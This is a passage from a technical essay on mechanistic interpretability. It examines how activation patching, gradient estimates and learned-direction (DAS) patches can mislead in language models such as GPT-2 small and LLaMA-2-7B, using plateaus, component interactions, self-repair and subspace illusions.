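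The exponent also does not prove that the network corrects errors. Training might make the network robust around the states it normally reaches, or later layers might move slightly abnormal activations back towards those states. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader argued that plateaus and sensitive directions would appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents information along directions, even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus have other explanations, but argue that the difference between concept and random directions still shows that the model treats them differently. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

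### Amplifying small noise and absorbing large noise

A result from research on pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller, seems inconsistent with plateaus. Each pruned layer passes a slightly wrong state to the next, and later layers can increase or reduce the error. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, simulated these errors in LLaMA-2-7B by adding Gaussian noise to the output of one layer at a time. They measured the drift in each later layer as the length of the difference between the perturbed and original states, divided by the length of the original state.

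When Jing and colleagues added noise of 1% of the state's length, about the size of the error from pruning, drift from early layers generally grew with depth, while drift from middle and late layers shrank. With noise of 0.01%, drift from all three layers they report (1, 12 and 24) grew with depth. They conclude that the network absorbs only large perturbations, which engage nonlinear parts such as softmax and normalisation.

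The drift can shrink without the network correcting anything, because the residual stream usually gets longer with depth. If the stream doubles in length while the difference between the two states stays the same, the drift halves. Jing and colleagues also found that the perturbed state turned back towards the original direction, but this could happen just because later layers add the same large vector to both states. This dilution can't explain why the result depends on the size of the noise, however, since it would affect 0.01% and 1% noise equally.

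Jing and colleagues used these measurements to decide how much to prune each layer of LLaMA-2-7B. With 70% of the weights removed, adjusting the layers this way lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 30.55 to 23.19 for one pruning method, while random adjustments raised it to 36.72. The layers' responses to 1% noise therefore contain information about which layers can tolerate damage, whatever the mechanism.

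### Responses proportional to the perturbation

Jaca and colleagues applied small perturbations around a single token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and followed them through the layers. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank near the end. Jaca and colleagues call the middle stretch a plateau, meaning a plateau over depth. The term "activation plateau" refers instead to a response that stays flat as the size of the perturbation changes.

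In those middle layers, the response followed a power law in the initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the perturbation doubles the response, as a linear approximation predicts. With an exponent of 0.993, increasing the perturbation tenfold increases the response by a factor of 9.84.

Luick found the same proportionality in three other models. He shrank one token's vector at the input of Gemma-2-2B, and the L2 response at every layer was proportional to the fraction removed, up to about 10%. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B, the response at the final layer was also proportional to the fraction removed, between 0.05% and 5%.

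Shrinking a vector is an unusual perturbation. Normalisation removes the change in length before the first attention layer, so the perturbation affects the network only by changing the size of the token's vector relative to what later layers add. Luick's prompts were also repeated sequences of random tokens. His results are good evidence of a linear response to shrinking on such prompts, but the response could differ for other directions or ordinary text.

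### Do these results fit together?

Expressing each perturbation as a fraction of the activation's length removes much of the apparent conflict.

| Size of the change | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Jing and colleagues, noise at three layers | Drift grows with depth |
| 0.05% to 5% | Luick, shrinking one token's vector | Response proportional to size |
| 1% | Jing and colleagues, noise at single layers | Drift generally grows from early layers and shrinks from middle and late ones |
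| Up to 68% | Heimersheim and Mendel, random rotations | Output barely changes |
| The full distance to another real activation | Janiak and colleagues, unrelated prompts | Little change, then a jump, then little change |

The response can be linear on a plateau, because a straight line can have a small slope. The exponent measures whether the response curve is straight, not how steep it is. In the toy network with 20 layers, the curve near 0 is almost a straight line with a slope of 0.012, so a sweep over tiny perturbations would give an exponent very close to 1. Giglemiani and colleagues describe the plateau as the linear part at the start of their curves.

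The layer at which the effect is measured also matters. Jaca and colleagues fitted their exponent in the middle of the network, where fewer layers could have flattened the curve than at the output. Even a sweep to much larger perturbations would probably show a weaker plateau there than at the output.

Amplification can also occur on a plateau. Suppose a perturbation equal to 1% of the difference between two activations grows fivefold by the last layer, while the full difference grows 20-fold. The network has amplified the perturbation, but it now amounts to only 0.25% of the full difference, so the start of the curve would look flat on a plot like Janiak and colleagues'.

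The change from amplification to absorption in LLaMA-2-7B is harder to reconcile with the linear measurements. If the response is proportional to the perturbation, the network must amplify 0.01% noise and 1% noise by the same factor. The studies could agree about noise near the input, where Jing and colleagues found growth at both sizes. But at middle and later layers, they found growth at one size and shrinkage at the other. Luick and Jaca and colleagues did not perturb those layers, so the network may respond nonlinearly there. Still, it would be surprising if 1% noise were too large for a linear approximation in the middle of one network when 5% was small enough at the input of others.

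Rounding is another possible explanation, and could by itself make a drift of 0.01% grow with depth. Jing and colleagues report using FP16, in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.05% to 0.1% of their value. For an entry of typical size, noise of 0.01% is five to ten times smaller than that spacing. Rounding would erase some of the noise when it is added, and later layers would then round the two slightly different states differently, creating new differences at every step. Rounding would matter much less for noise of 1%, which is larger than the spacing.

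Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between the two behaviours rules out a numerical artefact. But the influence of rounding would also fade smoothly as the noise increased. Repeating the experiment with 32-bit numbers would show whether the growth at 0.01% is real.

### What a gradient misses on a plateau

Suppose we want to know whether the early activation at "very" makes the model continue "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet". Replacing it with the activation from a prompt that ends with "was in" changes the continuation to "a". But the response curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the gradient on either prompt will greatly underestimate the effect. In the toy network, the first-order effect is 1.2% of the finite effect.

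Plateaus may also help explain why Nanda's gradient estimates were poor for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a problem he blamed mainly on layer normalisation. Shinkle and Heimersheim found plateaus in a model without layer normalisation, so correcting for layer normalisation may not make the estimates accurate for patches in early layers, where the change passes through many MLPs.

Averaging several gradients along the path works only if the points are close enough together to sample the boundary well. Suppose the whole change occurs within 5% of the path, so the slope there is 20 times the total effect. Five evenly spaced gradients may all miss this stretch, giving an estimate of zero. If one falls inside it, the average is 20/5, or four times the true effect. A sweep of a few dozen forward passes would show where the boundary lies.

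The position of the boundary also matters for steering, where researchers add a direction to the residual stream to change what the model writes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B as it completed "The other day I met someone who". When they rotated the activation by 30° towards poverty, the model wrote a story about a man who could not afford food. A 20° rotation towards the female end of Gender produced a story about a woman's earrings, and a 30° rotation towards a mixture of the two produced a story about a homeless woman.

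These are individual samples at chosen angles, so they do not show how the text changes as the strength increases. If steering follows the same response curve as the plateau experiments, steering along a direction will have very little effect until the activation reaches the boundary, after which a modest increase in strength will have a large effect. So a researcher who tries one weak setting and sees no change should increase the strength before concluding that the direction does not matter.

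## Measuring several components: why finite effects do not add up

Researchers often patch components one at a time and then make a claim about a whole circuit. But the separate effects can add up to much more or much less than the effect of patching the same components together.

### An AND gate and an OR gate

The earlier toy network output the product of two activations, x and y. If both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the network behaves like an AND gate. The metric x + y − xy behaves like an OR gate, because either activation alone is enough to make it 1. Removing an activation means giving it its corrupted value in the clean run. The table shows how much each gate's output falls when activations are removed and rises when they are restored.

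| Intervention | AND: xy | OR: x + y − xy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing x or y alone | 1 | 0 |
| Removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate for removing both | 2 | 0 |
| Restoring x or y alone | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate for restoring both | 0 | 2 |

The gradient gives the exact effect of changing x or y alone, because each formula is a straight line in x when y is fixed. For a joint patch, it just adds the two separate effects:

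∇M · (δ₁ + δ₂) = ∇M · δ₁ + ∇M · δ₂

The finite effect also includes an interaction. Starting from the clean run, changing x by δx and y by δy changes the AND metric by δx + δy + δxδy, where δxδy is the interaction term. Removing both sets δx = δy = −1, so the metric changes by −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The OR metric changes by only −δxδy, so the effect of removing both comes entirely from the interaction.

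As the changes get smaller, the interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects. If x and y each fall by only 0.1, the AND metric falls by 0.19, close to the 0.2 you get by adding the separate effects.

First-order effects add up in this way only if neither component feeds into the other. Suppose head B copies the output of head A, and the metric equals B's output. Overwriting A, B or both with 0 lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the first-order effects of A and B add up to −2. This happens because A acts only through B, and overwriting B cuts that path. Curvature isn't the cause, since the network is linear. Removing components gives the same results for this chain as for an AND gate. Restoring A alone distinguishes them, because it restores the chain's full output but none of the AND gate's.

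### The interaction inside a single patch

Even the effect of a single patch depends on the components that are not patched. Vaidvanathan and colleagues analyse this by comparing a component with its bypass, which is everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without going through the component. For an attention head, the bypass contains the stream from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in its layer.

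Let Y(b, m) be the metric when the bypass has value b and the component has value m. A 1 stands for the clean value and a 0 for the corrupted one. Four runs then define three quantities:

- The natural indirect effect, or NIE, is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). This is the effect of removing the component.
- The pure indirect effect, or PIE, is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). This is the effect of restoring it.
- The interaction, or INT, is NIE − PIE.

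The total effect, Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), equals PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE is the pure direct effect, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). For the AND gate, these terms are 0 + 0 + 1, and for the OR gate they are 1 + 1 − 1. (Statisticians use the names differently. Pearl's natural indirect effect, which causal tracing measures, is the PIE here.)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive their bound on this interaction, described earlier, from an exact formula:

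INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average Hessian over all combinations of partial changes in the two.

Making the patch smaller does not solve the problem. If the researcher moves the component only a tenth of the way but still compares the clean and corrupted contexts, δ_B stays the same, so the interaction shrinks only about as fast as the effect. In GPT-2 small, INT grew roughly linearly with the size of the patch for the six heads tested. Gradients have the same problem because they also depend on the context. In the AND gate, the slope with respect to x is 1 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 0.

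Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, and say that noising measures this effect plus the interaction. I find the word "pure" misleading, because the PIE also depends on a context, the corrupted one. In the AND gate, the PIE of x is zero only because y is missing.

The terms can be measured exactly in a neural network, which is often impossible in ordinary statistics. In the earlier example of the training course, suppose that the skill people gain affects both their wages and their chance of earning the certificate. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that data then can't determine the natural effect of the course through the certificate without further assumptions, even if researchers measure skill. They may instead estimate interventional effects, which compare outcomes under randomly assigned values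 of the mediator.

### A head that ranks second or 142nd

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the John and Mary task. In each corrupted prompt, all the names were replaced so that none appeared twice. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for five heads from the known circuit.

| Head | Role | Removing (NIE) | Restoring (PIE) | INT |
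|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the correct name | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Copies the correct name | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repetition | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | 0.451 | 0.001 | 0.451 |

Restoring head 9.9 adds the name "Mary" to the corrupted run, which strongly favours the right answer. Restoring head 5.5 does almost nothing, probably because information about which name was repeated can't help later heads find "Mary" in a prompt that doesn't contain it. In the clean run, head 5.5 matters far more than head 9.9.

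Head 9.6 ranks second by restoration but 142nd by removal, because removing it slightly improves the answer. The drop is partly due to ranking effects by their signed values. By absolute size, its removal effect would rank ninth. Using absolute size helps less with head 8.6, which ranks first by removal but has a restoration effect close to zero.

How well the two rankings agree depends on the corrupted prompts. Their correlation was 0.509 with these prompts and 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the names. But with swapped names, all four induction heads, including 5.5, were outside the top 26 in the ranking by removal. Close agreement between the rankings is therefore not evidence that the top of either one contains the whole circuit.

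The problem may not appear at all in artificial test networks. Researchers sometimes test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, whose circuits they know exactly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A method that works well on these networks could therefore still fail on a trained language model.

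### Removing whole groups

For two patched components, the cross-interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. It is −1 for the AND gate and +1 for the OR gate, opposite in sign to INT. A larger group has one such term for every subset of two or more components, so the 26 heads of the John and Mary circuit have about 67 million.

Removing those 26 heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while their separate effects add up to 5.66. Removing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. Removing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, although the effects of removing the two groups separately add up to about 6.2. Removing the 118 heads when the circuit was already gone therefore raised the logit difference by 1.08, which means that heads that helped the model with the circuit present harmed it without the circuit.

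Separate effects can also add up to less than the joint effect. On the task of predicting the year a war ended, removing the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2 small lowered the metric by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. The two layers apparently overlap in function, so each matters more when the other is missing.

The interactions don't always fit the roles researchers have assigned to the heads. The effect of removing backup head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name-copying heads were removed, as expected of a backup head. But for backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which also have a negative INT, the effect changed by at most 0.02. A negative INT therefore shows that a head matters less in the clean context, but not which other head is responsible.

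### The network's reaction to a removal

When a researcher removes a component, later layers process a different residual stream and may partly make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, and the more general term is self-repair.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, it first calculated the direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer when nothing else changes. It then replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts and recalculated the direct effects of all later layers.

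In one example, removing attention layer 18, which had raised the logit of the preferred answer, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

At that rate, removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only 0.6, because later layers would restore 1.4. The finite effect of 0.6 correctly measures the result of removing the layer, but it is less than a third of the layer's direct contribution in the intact model.

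Earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. This model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same phenomenon for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

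The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model did better without the head, and for some heads there was no clear relation between the direct effect and how much removing the head hurt performance. Multiplying a removal effect by a fixed factor therefore can't correct it for self-repair.

Some of the compensation comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation magnifies everything that remains. If S is the scaling factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, then with no other reaction

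change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, although elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair.

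Individual neurons also compensate for a missing head. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron in the final MLP layer that compensated most made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons often make the answer less likely in the intact model, and do so less when the head is missing. In Pythia-160M, the compensating neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

### Does a gradient register self-repair?

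A gradient includes the response of every later layer to a tiny change, so it includes any compensation that begins with the smallest change. Suppose a component contributes x to the metric, with x = 1 in the clean run, and a backup contributes 0.7(1 − x). The slope of the metric with respect to x is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and removing the component also lowers the metric by 0.3.

Now suppose the backup contributes nothing until x falls below 0.5, and then contributes 1.4(0.5 − x). Removing the component still lowers the output by 0.3, but the gradient in the clean run is 1, which doesn't reflect any of the backup's compensation.

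Real networks show both kinds of behaviour. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient registers self-repair within attention. If s is the list of attention weights and gₖ is the rate at which the output changes with weight k, the slope with respect to attention score j is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When all the positions with substantial weight carry the same information, their values of g are equal and the slope is close to zero. The earlier example, in which a head divided its attention between two such positions, is a special case.

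Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on their thresholds for counting a weight as substantial and two contributions as similar. But in these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, as in an OR gate.

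Ordinary gradients also account for the change in layer normalisation, unless the researcher holds the scaling factor constant. Kramár and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of some neurons nearly cancel, which is further evidence that gradients include the responses of later layers.

Nanda's backup heads are evidence on the other side, because the gradient could reveal a redundant head that a full patch missed.

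McGrath and colleagues compared full removals of a layer across different prompts and found that compensation was approximately linear in the size of the layer's direct effect. At layer 23, for instance, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This doesn't show that compensation grows steadily as a researcher gradually removes a layer on one prompt, so gradients may not capture it well. A sweep that recorded the later layers' direct effects at each step of the removal would test this.

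### Rankings and shares

Self-repair interferes less with finding important components than with measuring the size of their effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even after losing much of their apparent effect. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that 30% of a large effect is still visible. This holds when the compensation is partial, but a component with a perfect backup has a removal effect of zero, so a search based on removal effects will miss it.

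A sensible search therefore removes and restores each component, and keeps those with a large positive or negative effect in either test. This takes two forward passes per component, plus the shared clean and corrupted runs. The researcher can then remove the selected components in pairs and as a group. Testing every pair among 20 heads takes 190 more passes per prompt, compared with 10,296 for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

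In the AND gate, removing either x or y alone eliminates 100% of the total effect, and restoring either one alone recovers 0%. "x mediates all of the effect" is therefore an accurate report of the first measurement, and "x mediates none of it" of the second, but neither describes a share of the effect that belongs to x alone.

In the causal tracing results for GPT-2 XL, restoring one early state recovered 47% of the total effect, and restoring ten attention layers at the end of the prompt recovered 43%. Here too, the effects don't necessarily add up to 90%, because the attention layers may well carry information from the early site. In that case, both restorations recover much of the same effect.

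Researchers can make the shares add up by choosing a rule for dividing the interaction. Integrated gradients along the straight line assigns half of the effect to x and half to y, in both the AND gate and the OR gate. This is a reasonable way to divide the joint effect, but it doesn't predict the result of removing x alone, which eliminates all of the effect in the AND gate and none of it in the OR gate. A claim about a single component should include the state of the other components, as in "restoring this state while the rest of the subject remained corrupted recovered 47% of the lost probability."

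## Detecting effects that the network does not produce by itself

A patch can change the output through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The change is real and repeatable, but it doesn't show that the network uses the patched activation when it runs by itself. This happens most easily when a researcher patches only part of an activation or sets an activation to a value that no input produces.

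### Patching one direction of an activation

Suppose a network represents a concept along a single direction in an activation, given by a vector d of length 1. A researcher can patch that direction and leave everything perpendicular to it alone. Instead of the full δ, this patch adds only

(d · δ) d

A common way to find d is distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts d by gradient descent until the patch makes the network give the other prompt's answer.

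Patching along d changes the output only if the activations differ along d and the output responds to changes along d. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that d can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Its toy network, also analysed in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), stores an input x as the vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x.

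Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

When x rises from 0 to 1, δ = (1, 0, 1). Patching along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) and raises the output from 0 to 1, just as patching the whole vector would. But the patch does not change the third number, which carries x to the output in the unpatched network. Patching either of the other two numbers alone has no effect, because no later computation uses the first and the second is zero for both inputs.

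### An MLP that does nothing until one direction changes

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers mainly through a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a direction that carries this signal, once in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names.

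The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the network gives both names the same logit.

| Where they patched | Whole activation | Learned direction | Only the part of the direction that later computation reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

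Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one learned direction within it nearly halved the logit difference. The MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so its output matrix must map at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space to zero. Removing the part of the learned direction that the matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the effect, which would not have happened if that part were irrelevant to the patch. The activations differed between the prompts along that part, and patching the full direction turned this difference into a change along the part that affects the output.

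Makelov and colleagues still found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the success of the search is very weak evidence of what the original MLP had learned.

They found a stronger version of the illusion in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could switch the model's answer, while patching all the MLP's neurons had a negligible effect. They also proved that such a patch is equivalent, at the patched token, to a small permanent edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it.

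Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons vary with the passing signal, and its output matrix can write almost any vector, including the one that the later component reads. They recommend patching the residual stream because all the information must pass through it. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the illusion still occurs in the toy network, where everything passes through the three patched numbers.

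### How far interventions leave the natural range

Combining parts of two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that among convex regions, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

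They also measured the divergence in language models, for three interventions:

- adding the average difference between two conditions
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder
- patching a subspace found by DAS

Grant and colleagues compared the patched and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points in one set have to move to match the other set. For all three interventions, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. They show the distances only in plots, so the experiment is better evidence that divergence is common than of how large it is.

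Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore it, and it can be harmless even if they use it. For instance, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 0.5 has no effect, even if 0.5 never naturally occurs with the rest of the activation. But the same change could invalidate an experiment about how the network computes the number.

Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher mistakes that pathway for the network's usual mechanism. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads four numbers using three neurons:

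- neuron 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- neuron 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- neuron 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the neurons' activations, and a positive score means class A. The patch adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B state.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
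| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states count as class A, but (0, 0, 1, 0) reaches that class through neuron 3, which is inactive for every natural state. Grant and colleagues say that the patch works only by activating an unnatural circuit. This is true of (0, 0, 1, 0) but not of (0, 0, 1, 1), whose patched version uses neuron 1.

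They suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between natural class A states. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class A states and has a score of 0. So an effect can also disappear because a blend of two natural class A states does not function as one.

Some harm appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number c that comes from the context. The patched version of (0, 0, 1, 0) gives A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Natural states don't give C until c exceeds 1.25. (The paper gives this threshold as 1, but at 1 the score for C is zero and B still scores higher.) An experiment that used only small values of c would miss the switch from A to C.

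### Training interventions to stay closer

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second loss, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. If a patch should produce a state in which one variable equals u and another equals w, they average natural activations in which the variables have those values. The loss is half the squared distance between the patched activation and this average, minus half the cosine similarity between the two. A weight sets its strength relative to the usual DAS loss.

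In a Llama-based model, small weights on the new loss reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy, which is how often the patched network gave the intended answer. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with a version of the new loss alone lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The learned directions also transferred better to classes not used in their training.

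Across 30 training runs, larger distances predicted lower accuracy on the new classes, with a slope of −0.34. At that slope, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

### When one direction does more than the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied a different warning sign, a learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation containing it. They use the term "readout" for the state at the last position after the last layer. The readout alone determines the output, so replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. They call this effect T.

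One prompt was a movie review that ended "This movie is", with "great" or "terrible" as the answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction that DAS had learned at the readout moved the answer by 2.98T. Across fourteen models and many tasks, patching the learned direction had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases.

Almost no computation follows the readout, so a first-order calculation is accurate there. If w is the gradient, the whole patch has an effect of w · δ, and patching only along d has an effect of (w · d)(d · δ). If we split δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to w · δ. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

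For example, let δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between δ and w adds (0.854, 0.354), for an effect of 1.207. The remaining, perpendicular part has an effect of −0.207. The directional patch raises the second number by 0.354, although the change of prompt does not affect that number.

When all the prompts share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole patch's effect, is

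½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average δ. At 45° this is 1.21. The median angle in tasks with two possible answers was 79.7°, which gives 3.3.

The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours these directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz penalised the squared difference between the effect and T instead, the effects of the learned directions differed from T by a median of only 3.0%, so the usual objective causes most of the excess. The excess also affects how methods compare on CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks them by the size of their effects. DAS typically scores two to three times as high there as patching the whole state.

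An excess and the subspace illusion can each occur without the other. Makelov and colleagues argue from several further tests that their residual stream direction is faithful to the network's computation, yet its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. The misleading direction in their toy network produces no excess, since its effect is exactly the same as that of the whole state.

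### Opening an attention route

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found excesses inside the network, and many depended on attention. At the word "cherished" in the movie review, patching the whole state after layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09T, while patching a learned direction moved it by 0.86T. Freezing all later attention weights at their unpatched values removed 89% of the learned direction's effect. Freezing removes none of the effect at the readout, because no attention follows it.

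A patch can open such a route because attention weights come from a softmax. If a position has attention weight α, its odds are α/(1 − α), and raising its score by r multiplies those odds by eʳ. The weight becomes large only when r reaches about log(1/α), which is log(100) ≈ 4.6 for α = 0.01.

| Rise in score | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4.6 | 50.1% |
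| 6 | 80.3% |

As with the saturated head, the gradient accounts for only a small part of this change. For a rise of 4.6, the first-order estimate of the weight is only 5.6%.

Patching along a learned direction can raise the score even when the whole patch does not. Let a be the gradient of the score with respect to the patched activation. Suppose a has length 2, δ has length 5, and they are perpendicular. To first order, the whole patch changes the score by a · δ = 0, and the weight stays at 1%. Patching only the component of δ along the direction halfway between a and δ raises the score by half the product of their lengths, which is 5, and the weight rises to 60%. This patch has length 3.5, so it is shorter than the natural change δ.

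The calculation applies only to the first layer that reads the patched state. In the movie review, no head in that layer raised its attention to "cherished" by more than 0.02, and Tanyel and Ayvaz show the rise in a later layer. The formula explains how a route can open, but it does not reliably identify which routes will, and it predicted which effects would depend on attention no better than simpler measures did.

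### Four checks and their blind spots

The most direct check is to patch the whole state at the same site. The result can be misleadingly small if the site works only together with another one, as in an AND gate. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patch the site together with one other region of the same layer, subtract the other region's own effect, and use the larger of the two results. In six small models, learned directions still had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 15,998 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect even though the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

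A researcher measures how far the patched activation is from natural ones at the same layer and position. The comparison should also include a second natural sample as a baseline, since no two sets of activations match exactly.

To check the role of attention, the researcher repeats the patch with all later attention weights frozen. In the six small models, this removed 58% of the total excess but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patches.

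Shrinking the patch shows whether the effect fades smoothly. For the state (0, 0, 1, 0) in the network with three neurons, the score stays at zero until the patch reaches two thirds of its full size, when neuron 3 switches on. In the attention example, a patch at half its full size raises the weight to only 11%.

The table applies the checks to the toy examples. The last row is the saturated head from earlier sections, whose effect is natural.

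| Example | Natural route? | Larger than the whole-state effect? | Leaves the natural states? | Disappears with frozen attention? | Shrinks out of proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant number in (x, 0, x) | No | No | Yes | No attention | No |
| Neuron 3 | No | No, on average | Yes | No attention | Yes |
| Attention weight of 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saturated head | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

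Distance is the only check that classifies all four correctly, but it is harder to use in real networks, because harmless divergence also increases the distance and a limited sample can't show every state that ordinary inputs produce. Frozen attention and shrinking both wrongly flag the saturated head. Activation plateaus would also cause false alarms, because the output can change abruptly even on a path between two natural states.

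When the checks disagree, the researcher can apply Makelov and colleagues' test by removing the part of d that does not affect later layers. In the toy network, this leaves only the dormant second number, and the effect vanishes. The part to remove is easy to identify for an MLP's output matrix but much harder to identify for the rest of a deep network.

### What the network can do

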